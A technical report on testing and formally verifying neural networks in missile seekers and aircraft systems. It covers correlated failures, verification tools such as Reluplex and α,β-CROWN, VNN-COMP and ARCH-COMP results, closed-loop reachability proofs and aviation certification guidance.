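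For the seeker, a programme can restrict when the weapon is used so that the enemy has fewer ways to exploit a weakness. The flawed classifier always misses netted vehicles at long range in fog. The enemy decides whether to use netting, but the commander can prevent that failure by forbidding long-range shots in fog. The programme must first find the weakness through scenario search, and the restriction rules out some shots. For conditions that the commander can't forbid, approval should be based on performance in the worst tested cell instead of the average.

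### Copies that fail together

A military may field thousands of missiles with identical networks. If each missile has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that ten or more of 1,000 fail is about one in nine million. If they all fail under the same circumstances, there could be a one-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 fail at once. Both cases average one failure per 1,000 missiles, so a test that measures only the average can't distinguish them.

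The effect is large even for two missiles. Averaged over all conditions, the flawed seeker misses 9.3% of vehicles, so a planner who assumed independence would expect two missiles fired at the same vehicle to both miss 0.9% of the time. But both always miss in the 48 bad combinations. In the other 816 they each miss 4% of the time, and even if those misses are independent, the true figure is

(48 ÷ 864) × 1 + (816 ÷ 864) × 0.04² ≈ 5.7%

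Firing more missiles barely helps, because the chance that all of them miss can't fall below 48 ÷ 864, or 5.6%.

The usual remedy is to use different designs. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately developed programs are more reliable together than one alone, but the gain is much smaller than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. If θ(x) is the chance that a newly developed version fails on input x, the chance that two separately developed versions both fail is

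average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

Multiplying two networks' failure rates gives the probability that both fail only if their failures are independent. Networks trained on different images may still both fail when fog reduces an object to a few grey pixels, because the image contains too little information. Adding a radar is more promising because fog affects it much less than an infrared camera, although the enemy may have a decoy that fools both sensors.

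Fielding the weapon in stages also limits the damage from a shared failure. Salako and Muhammad cite a method by Bishop and colleagues for self-driving cars, in which a small fleet operates first and its safe record justifies a larger one. A military could similarly carry the seekers on peacetime flights with no warhead and record every object they would have accepted as a target. This would reveal shared failures on ordinary traffic before thousands of missiles depended on the same network, but probably not failures caused by methods an enemy was holding back for a war.

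## Proving properties of a neural network

A seeker that passes three million tests may still fail on the next image. Formal verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set. It involves no sampling, so the result needs no confidence level. But it works only if engineers can write down both the set of inputs and the property, and a computer can finish the proof.

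### The verification problem

Given a network N, a set of inputs X and a condition P on the output, the task is to prove that

for every x in X, N(x) satisfies P

Verification programs usually search for a counterexample, an input in the specified set whose output violates the property. If the program finds one, the property is false and engineers can examine the input. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

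Most of a network's arithmetic is easy to analyse. Multiplying by weights and adding are linear operations, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input satisfies a list of linear conditions. The difficulty comes from the ReLUs, each of which is "on" when it passes its total through and "off" when it outputs zero. The whole network becomes linear once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

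No known method avoids this explosion in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, show that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list, such as "a or b or not c", is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can compute a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

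clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

A clause equals 1 if at least one of its terms is true and 0 if none is. "Not x" is 1 − x, and the sum of n clauses equals n only if all of them are true. A program that could always decide quickly whether the sum can reach n could therefore decide quickly, for any set of clauses, whether they can all be true at once.

The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal zero achieves this, because between 0 and 1 the expression is zero only at the two ends. (The formula that Katz and colleagues print for this step also lets x = 0.5 through, but the repair is easy and the result stands.)

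NP-completeness describes the worst case. In practice, when the input set is small, the totals entering most ReLUs often keep the same sign throughout the set, so the verifier doesn't need to consider both the positive and negative cases for those ReLUs.

### A small proof

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y = h₁ + h₂

The aim is to prove that y is always below 3.

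The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the lowest and highest possible values at each step. Both totals lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent. h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 2 at once, since h₁ reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and h₂ only if x₂ is −1.

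Splitting into cases restores the connection:

| h₁ | h₂ | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

In every case y is at most 2, which proves the property. Existing tools differ mainly in how they avoid checking every case.

### How the tools work

Constraint solvers such as Reluplex extend the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU. In the example, it would search for an input that makes y at least 3. It might try h₁ = h₂ = 1.5 with x₁ = x₂ = 0, which satisfies all the linear equations but neither ReLU. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and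 colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the method to convolutional networks, which engineers commonly use for images.

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For a total z between −M and M, the output h must satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ z + M(1 − b), h ≤ M × b

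The constraints force h to equal z when b is 1 and zero when b is 0. General-purpose optimisers can solve the resulting problem, but they may need many splits. Katz and colleagues tested eight simple properties on two networks, with a four-hour limit for each. The commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three, and the best general constraint solvers solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds for each.

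Bound propagation replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) never rises above 1 + z/2. Applying this line to both ReLUs in the example gives

y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 = 2 + x₁ ≤ 3

This is much better than 4, because x₂ cancels out, but it still doesn't prove that y is below 3. The program therefore branches, for instance by treating positive and negative values of x₂ separately. When x₂ is between 0 and 1, the totals have narrower ranges and the lines fit more closely:

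y ≤ (2/3)(x₁ + x₂ + 1) + (1/3)(x₁ − x₂ + 2) = x₁ + x₂/3 + 4/3 ≤ 8/3

By symmetry the other half has the same limit, so two cases are enough instead of four. Repeating these steps is called branch and bound. The leading tool, α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and runs the calculations on a graphics processor. It can also branch on whether a ReLU is on or off.

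Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size, but its guarantee is probabilistic. The user adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise on each pixel is normal with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p (above one half), that answer cannot change for any image within a distance of

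R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Suppose the seeker's network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies of an image as "tank", with brightness running from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25. By the zero-failure formula, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, so R is about 0.62. In a 64 × 64 image, this allows every pixel to change by about 2.5 grey levels out of 255. The guarantee covers the vote over noisy copies, not the network's output for a single image, so the missile would also need to run the network on 1,000 copies of each frame in flight, or 30,000 times a second at 30 frames a second.

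### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known verification problem comes from ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tells the aircraft how to turn to avoid an intruding aircraft. The original design stored this advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which worried developers because certified avionics have little memory. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes.

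Each network handles one combination of the previous advice, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine values. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters.

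Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties and applied Reluplex to them:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 ran out of time | 110 |
| 2. Same conditions: "clear" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
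| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never advise "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never advise "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: advise strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: advise "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
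| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: advise "clear" or weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: advise strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, a second region: advise "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 without an answer. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

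The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a fault that simulations had already shown. The network's output differed from that of the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this behavior was acceptable and that the property had been too strict.

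The proved properties cover only parts of the operating envelope. Property 3, for example, applies to intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, with both aircraft flying fast. Even together, the ten properties don't prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how the aircraft move after the advice.

### What the tools can handle now

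Researchers compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each case consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN came first in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and again in 2026, against 12 other tools (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

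In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The time limit averaged about 140 seconds per case. Results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Cases | Average time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 116 s | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 100 s | 62% |
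| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 480 s | 80% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 100 s | 80% |
| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | 18 | 1,200 s | 100% |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu case, including property 7 and the four cases of property 1 that Reluplex had failed to solve. In 2017, Reluplex's successful proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each. The French tool PyRAT solved the 45 cases that appear to be property 1 in under three seconds each, though on different hardware. This speed is useful after retraining, because a team can recheck every property without test flights. The competition's new file format also allows properties that involve several networks, so a team could try to prove that a retrained network never differs from the old one by more than a stated amount.

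A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 cases change only a single pixel, which leaves most of the ReLUs fixed as active or inactive. The transformers, which are much smaller but use more complicated arithmetic, were harder. For the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, the tools found counterexamples but did not prove any properties.

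The 94% also depends on which cases the organisers included. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 46% of them, but the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out cases that a basic method can prove. The figure therefore doesn't measure a programme's chance of proving a property of its own seeker.

Certified training can make a network easier to verify, but it can also reduce accuracy. In one 2026 benchmark, a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes was trained to resist changes of up to 2 grey levels per pixel. It classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that its classification was both correct and robust for 66%. For a network of the same design trained to resist changes of up to 8 levels, the corresponding figures were 57% and 35%.

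In its February 2025 guidebook, DoD presents formal methods as a complement to physical testing. The guidebook names three families of methods for neural networks: constraint solving, mixed-integer programming and global optimisation. To show how large a network these methods can handle, it cites a 2018 result in which the tool Neurify verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. When DoD published the guidebook, tools could already verify properties of far larger networks, such as VGG-16, which has about 13.6 million neurons, counting from its standard layer sizes. The guidebook also doesn't mention bound propagation, which the leading tools rely on.

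DoD's other advice is less dated. It warns that test teams would need real expertise to use formal methods, and permission to install the tools. It also says that proofs of safety depend on whether analysts can identify which outputs are hazardous, and faster computers don't help them do that.

### Nobody can define a tank

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can write "the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet ahead" as two inequalities. Inputs can be bounded in the same way for three networks from Collins Aerospace that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 cases for these networks, including some on how the estimate should change with the readings.

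The seeker's inputs are pixels, and the property that matters is that it accepts every image that shows a tank. Nobody can write a formula for the set of all such images, and a missile that had one wouldn't need a network.

Engineers prove a robustness property instead. For a test image x₀ and a distance ε,

if |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then N(x) = N(x₀)

A local robustness proof shows that small changes to a particular image, including adversarial ones, can't change the classifier's answer. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is also perfectly robust. The proof also doesn't cover images of a second tank, or of the same tank from another angle.

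The robustness proof also does not cover weather or camouflage. Suppose fog halves the contrast of an image by mixing every pixel equally with mid-grey. A white pixel then drops from 255 to about 191, a change of 64 levels, whereas the certified networks above withstand changes of between 2 and 8. Netting can change the pixels on a vehicle by even more. If ε is raised far enough to cover such changes, robustness becomes impossible. At 128 levels, the image halfway between any tank image and any bus image lies within ε of both, so no classifier that distinguishes the two can be robust around each of them.

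Semantic perturbations are a better approach. Engineers describe the change itself with a few numbers and put the formula in front of the network. For the simple fog above,

x(t) = t × x₀ + (1 − t) × grey

and the property becomes "the network accepts x(t) for every t between 0.5 and 1". The tool now has to search a line instead of a space with 4,096 dimensions, and a proof would cover every intermediate density of this fog.

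Several 2026 benchmarks use the same idea. In one, a second network shears handwritten digits by varying amounts, and six tools solved all 72 cases. In another, the networks recognise indoor objects while the camera moves, and three tools solved 99 of the 100 cases. However, the camera movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, whereas a missile's camera moves by metres between frames.

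For netting, engineers might train a generator network on pictures of camouflaged vehicles and verify the generator and the classifier together. The proof would cover every image the generator can produce from a stated range of settings. The team would have to validate the generator as it would a simulator, using live comparisons to check whether real netting looks like those images. An enemy could also use a pattern that the generator cannot produce, which the proof would not cover.

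### Errors in the proof

Most verification tools model arithmetic as exact, but a missile's processor rounds every result. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100 million first and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in different orders can therefore produce different results, and for an input very close to a decision boundary, the network may give an answer that the proof excluded.

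The verification tools themselves make rounding errors. Reluplex checked its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and repaired its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct result. PyRAT's developers do claim that it handles rounding correctly when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ladner and colleagues had to set special rules for claimed counterexamples that fall short of violating a property by 0.0001 or less, because the verdict can depend on which software runs the network.

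A programme can reduce the problem of rounding error by proving a stronger property. It can prove that the score for "tank" exceeds the score for "bus" by at least 0.001, not just that it is higher, then show separately that rounding can't change the gap by that much. It should also verify the version it will field. If engineers convert the network to 8-bit numbers to fit the missile's processor, the result is a different network, and a proof about the original may not apply to it.

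Verification tools also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong answers or for failing to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, received 94 penalties and α,β-CROWN received one. Agate received 955, many because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A false claim of proof is harder to catch, because the only sign may be a counterexample that nobody has found. On the vision-transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The vision-transformer benchmark also excluded cases in which an ordinary attack finds a counterexample, so its scoring was unlikely to expose a false claim of proof.

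Benchmarks with known answers help catch errors in verifiers. One uses networks built from 3-SAT problems that its designer had already solved, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. SuperSimple received 14 penalties on that benchmark's 100 cases. Another contains counterexamples hidden where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN received its only penalty there.

A stronger remedy is to make the tool write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. For the example network, the proof would list the four on-off cases and the inequalities to add in each. When h₁ is on and h₂ is off, y equals x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2, so y cannot reach 3. The checker only has to confirm that the list includes every case and that the sums are right, so its code can be short enough for a person to review.

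Independent checking is becoming more important as AI writes more of the verification tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude Code write Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, over two months. It solved 3,108 cases and received no penalties, but an accrediting official would still want better evidence than a clean competition record. Several research groups have built tools that produce checkable proofs. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

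Even a perfectly checked proof covers only the network's response to a given input. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition for networks that control a moving system, where each output changes the next input.

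## Proofs for neural networks in aircraft and weapon control loops

An ACAS Xu network that never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead could still alternate every second between advising a weak left turn and a weak right turn. Each piece of advice would be acceptable alone, but the aircraft would fly almost straight at the intruder. Conversely, a flight controller may give one poor output without doing harm, because it gets a new reading a fraction of a second later and corrects the error.

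A proof about a flight therefore has to cover the closed loop, including both the network and the equations for the aircraft's motion. The survey *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) treats closed-loop proofs separately from proofs about a network alone, because their specifications describe the states of the vehicle.

### Following a set of states

Reachability analysis calculates where a vehicle could go from every starting state in a given set:

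1. Describe the starting states, for example every height error from −10 to 10 metres combined with every climb rate from −2 to 2 metres per second.
2. Bound the network's outputs for all those states, using a method such as bound propagation.
3. Use the equations of motion to find a set that contains every state the vehicle could pass through before the network's next output.
4. Check whether that set overlaps the unsafe states. If it doesn't, repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new set until the time limit.

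The exact set is usually too complicated to calculate, so tools use an over-approximation, a larger and simpler set that contains it. If the larger set avoids the unsafe states, so does every flight in the model. If it overlaps them, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that no flight can reach.

In the following example, e is the height error and v the climb rate. Every second they become

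e′ = e + v
v′ = v + u, where u = −0.2e − 0.8v

The formula for u stands in for a neural network, so that the exact answer is available for comparison. The simplest tool would store each set as a box, meaning one range for e and another for v:

| Time | Largest real height error | Largest error according to the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 1 s | 12.0 m | 12.0 m |
| 2 s | 10.4 m | 14.4 m |
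| 3 s | 7.7 m | 17.3 m |
| 5 s | 3.0 m | 24.9 m |
| 10 s | 0.1 m | 61.9 m |

The aircraft never strays more than 12 metres from its commanded height, but an analysis using the boxes can't prove that it stays within 15. As with interval arithmetic on a single network, separate ranges don't record how the variables are related. Every box includes an aircraft at the box's maximum height and maximum climb rate, although the controller makes a high aircraft descend.

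Better tools use shapes that keep track of the connection. A zonotope, which is a shape built by adding line segments together, would give the exact answer here. With a real network, the bounds in step 2 still add a little error each time. If every step adds an error ε and the loop multiplies existing errors by L, the total after k steps is

ε × (Lᵏ − 1) ÷ (L − 1)

If each step multiplies the existing error by L and adds ε = 0.1 metres, the error after 50 steps is 116 metres with L = 1.1 but never exceeds one metre with L = 0.9. Long flights are hard to verify mainly when the loop, or the tool's description of it, magnifies errors. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces reduces the error, but halving each of six ranges already produces 64 pieces.

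### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Engineers can avoid following the flight step by step if they find a suitable function of the state. A barrier certificate is a function B that satisfies three conditions:

- B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- Whenever B ≤ 0, it is still ≤ 0 one step later.

Together these conditions mean that the vehicle can never reach an unsafe state, however long it flies. A related proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Under standard conditions, this means that the vehicle approaches the target.

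For the height controller, V = (e + v)² + 3v² is a Lyapunov function. Substituting the equations above shows that V changes each second by

−(0.24e² + 0.32ev + 2.44v²)

which is negative unless e and v are both zero. V is at most 156 in the starting box, and at least 168.75 wherever the height error is 15 metres or more. B = V − 156 is therefore a barrier certificate, and it proves the limit that the boxes couldn't. The proof has no time limit and needed the equations for only one step.

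Developers can seldom write such a function by hand when a neural network is in the loop. Instead, they can train a second network to serve as the certificate, then have a verifier look for a state that breaks one of the conditions. They add any such state to the training data and repeat the process. The training needn't be trustworthy, because the verifier checks the finished certificate. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained controllers and certificates together and verified them with bound propagation. Their systems included one in which another network had to estimate part of the state from sensor readings.

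The conditions are hard to check when there are many state variables, because they have to hold throughout a region of states. Failure to find a certificate is also uninformative, because a suitable function may exist outside the family that the developers tried.

### Closed-loop results for collision avoidance

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) reported that aircraft following the network's advice could collide. They rounded the network's inputs to a grid, so that it gave one answer per cell, and worked backwards from collisions to see which encounters could lead to them. When they could not prove safety, they made the grid finer until they found encounters that also ended in a collision without rounding. They found these collisions even under assumptions that favoured the system, namely perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice,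 and an intruder that flew straight. The result concerns an early prototype, but it shows that proofs about single outputs had done little to establish that the system would prevent collisions.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) had more success with similar systems in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They proved that networks giving either horizontal or vertical advice were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within certain bounds. Looser bounds allowed potentially unsafe encounters.

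A closed-loop version of VerticalCAS, the experimental climb-or-descend adviser, is now a standard test for verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the encounter. The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder and descends towards it. One of nine small networks gives new advice every second, and the pilot responds with one of up to three accelerations. The aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder at each of the next ten seconds.

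Three choices a second for ten seconds make up to 59,049 different pilots. The tools considered only two, one who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder:

| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Proved safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Proved safe | Unsafe |
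| 25.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 28.5 ft/s | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The last two rows are not evidence against the networks. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is still only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds even if it pulls up with the greatest acceleration in the benchmark, so no advice could have met the requirement. The violations aren't near collisions either, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. The 22.5 ft/s row is more informative because the outcome there depends on how hard the pilot pulls up. Even the proofs of safety have a gap, because choosing the worst acceleration each second may not produce the worst encounter. A different choice early on might lead the network to give worse advice later.

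### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 benchmarks, divided into 23 cases. Together, the tools settled 21 of the cases, 14 with proofs and 7 with counterexamples, five of them from VerticalCAS. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the returning tools solved essentially the same cases as in 2025. The main change was speed. One tool, JuliaReach, cut the time for a double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14.

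All the controllers had fewer than about a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers, far smaller than the image networks that tools can verify in isolation. Results varied widely by tool for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Its network had to bring it to a height of about one metre within five seconds, from anywhere in a range of starting positions and speeds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove this. CROWN-Reach, which extends α,β-CROWN to closed loops, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each of six starting ranges to a hundredth of its width, which left a trillionth of the original set.

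All three tools that reported a result for an aeroplane benchmark found a counterexample. The result is weak evidence about real aircraft, because the benchmark's equations set the mass, the moments of inertia and gravity to 1 and lump the aerodynamics into the control forces. The set of starting states also includes angles at the limit that the controller must respect.

Modelling choices can even reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum within its limits on time, while a fourth, immrax, found a violation. The results differ because immrax models the network's output as changing continuously, whereas the benchmark updates it every 0.05 seconds. Engineers verifying a flight controller therefore need to model the timing of the computer that will run it.

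The training method also affects how hard a controller is to verify. For a robot that must avoid an obstacle, one network was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and another was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second.

### Controllers from defence research

Nobody solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark, which follows a reinforcement-learning task from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The network steers a 12-kilogram craft towards another, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it approaches:

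speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

in metres and seconds. Simulated flights appeared to obey the limit for the required 40 seconds, but CORA's over-approximation grew until it was useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the safety limit. The starting conditions probably contribute too. At the nearest starting point, 99 metres away, the limit is 0.403 metres per second, and the fastest craft in the starting set is already moving at 0.396. Almost any over-approximation will cross a margin that small. JuliaReach did prove safety after halving the range of starting speeds in each direction.

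The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored related work in its Assured Autonomy programme, which aimed at "continual assurance" of systems with learned components. Taylor Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University worked with the defence contractor Northrop Grumman on underwater vehicles. Johnson describes one problem as proving the robustness of networks that pick out obstacles in sonar data. This robustness is a property of the network alone. The programme's tools portal lists the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, from the first of these closed-loop competitions.

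Johnson and colleagues also developed a formation-flying task with an Air Force researcher. A learned wingman must come within a set distance of a point near the lead aircraft and stay there for a set time. The state consists of eight numbers, which are the two position coordinates, heading and speed of each aircraft.

Air combat would be much harder to verify, because the analysis must include every movement the opponent could choose. An opponent that can accelerate sideways at 9 g could be anywhere within about 1.1 kilometres to either side after five seconds. Proving that a learned pilot wins would soon become impossible, but proving that it stays above a minimum height might still be possible, since that depends mostly on its own aircraft. None of the competition's 12 benchmarks includes an opponent trying to defeat the controller.

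### A camera in the loop

Step 2 of reachability analysis needs the network's inputs for every state in the set. If those inputs are camera images, this would require knowing every image the camera could capture from each aircraft position, and there is no equation for computing them.

The easiest remedy is to replace the camera and its network with an assumed limit on their error. Suppose the height controller gets its reading from a camera that may be wrong by up to 5 metres. Each reading can then change the climb rate by up to 1 metre per second too much or too little. With this disturbance included, the analysis still gives a largest height error of 12 metres, so the 15-metre requirement holds. If the camera can be wrong by 16 metres, the requirement cannot be proved, because a constant error of that size makes the aircraft settle 16 metres from its commanded height. Engineers can use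 this calculation to find how accurate the camera must be, but they still have to show that it is that accurate in fog.

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network from the Assured Autonomy programme, became the usual test for more ambitious methods. It looks at an image from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, p, and the angle between its heading and the runway, θ. In one version, the aircraft then sets its steering angle in degrees to

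−0.74p − 0.44θ

with p in metres and θ in degrees. An aircraft 2 metres to one side and pointing 5 degrees further away steers back by about 3.7 degrees.

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues trained a generator network to draw the runway as the camera would see it. Its inputs are p, θ and a few numbers that account for other variation in the image. They analysed the generator and the controller's network together and proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

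Katz, Corso and colleagues estimated how many plausible images the generator covers, but they trained it on flight-simulator images, which may not have included any skid marks, for example.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead used probabilities in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*. They ran TaxiNet on a set of images and counted how often it reported each position when the aircraft was in another. A model checker can combine those frequencies with the aircraft's motion to calculate the probability of leaving the taxiway. But the calculation treats errors in successive images as independent at a given aircraft position. If the network is wrong in 10% of images and three wrong readings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway, the calculated probability is 0.1% for any three successive images. If the same skid mark causes errors in all three, the probability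 could be close to 10%.

A statistical contract can avoid this problem if it covers whole flights. Suppose the contract is that in 99% of flights, the camera's error never exceeds 5 metres. By the zero-failure formula, 299 flights without a larger error support this with 95% confidence. The reachability proof then shows that the aircraft meets its height limit in that 99% of flights. A contract that allows a larger error in 1% of images is much weaker, because it guarantees only a 40% chance that a flight with 60 images has no such error. Either contract holds only for the conditions tested, including the controller, since a different one would fly the camera to different places.

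### What civil aviation guidance accepts

EASA, the European aviation regulator, currently gives formal proof a supporting role. Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024) calls formal methods a promising way to show that a trained network is robust in adverse conditions, but says that they appear "limited to local evaluations". Developers could also use them to find adversarial inputs to add to the training data. EASA is firmer about the step in which developers convert a network to run on the aircraft's computer. It expects that they will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to verify that the conversion hasn't harmed the network's properties. None of these uses covers the path of the aircraft.

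Some of the groundwork came from ForMuLA, a study that EASA and Collins Aerospace published in April 2023. Its example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground. The study demonstrated proofs of stability, robustness and intended behaviour. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (2023) describes similar work and includes monotonicity, for example that the estimated life should never rise as the signs of wear get worse. The network's output doesn't affect how an aircraft flies, so the study didn't have to deal with a closed loop. EASA concluded that the tools needed further development to handle larger problems. Collins also had a commercial interest, since the project's goals included establishing the company as a technical leader, according to slides by Cofer (2023).

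The main international standard, ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983, is still unfinished. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Jahn's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives the target as of August 2025 as June 2026. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, the less critical ones. Levels A and B, which apply when a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, have no agreed guidance, so most networks that would fly a crewed aircraft directly are not covered. The same paper describes formal analysis of neural networks as a means of compliance that regulators are still exploring.

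The US Federal Aviation Administration has instead worked case by case. It agreed with Collins on how to certify a small network that recommends cruising altitudes. This is a level D function, and the pilot makes the decision. The verification evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe from Collins's initial submission consisted of test results.

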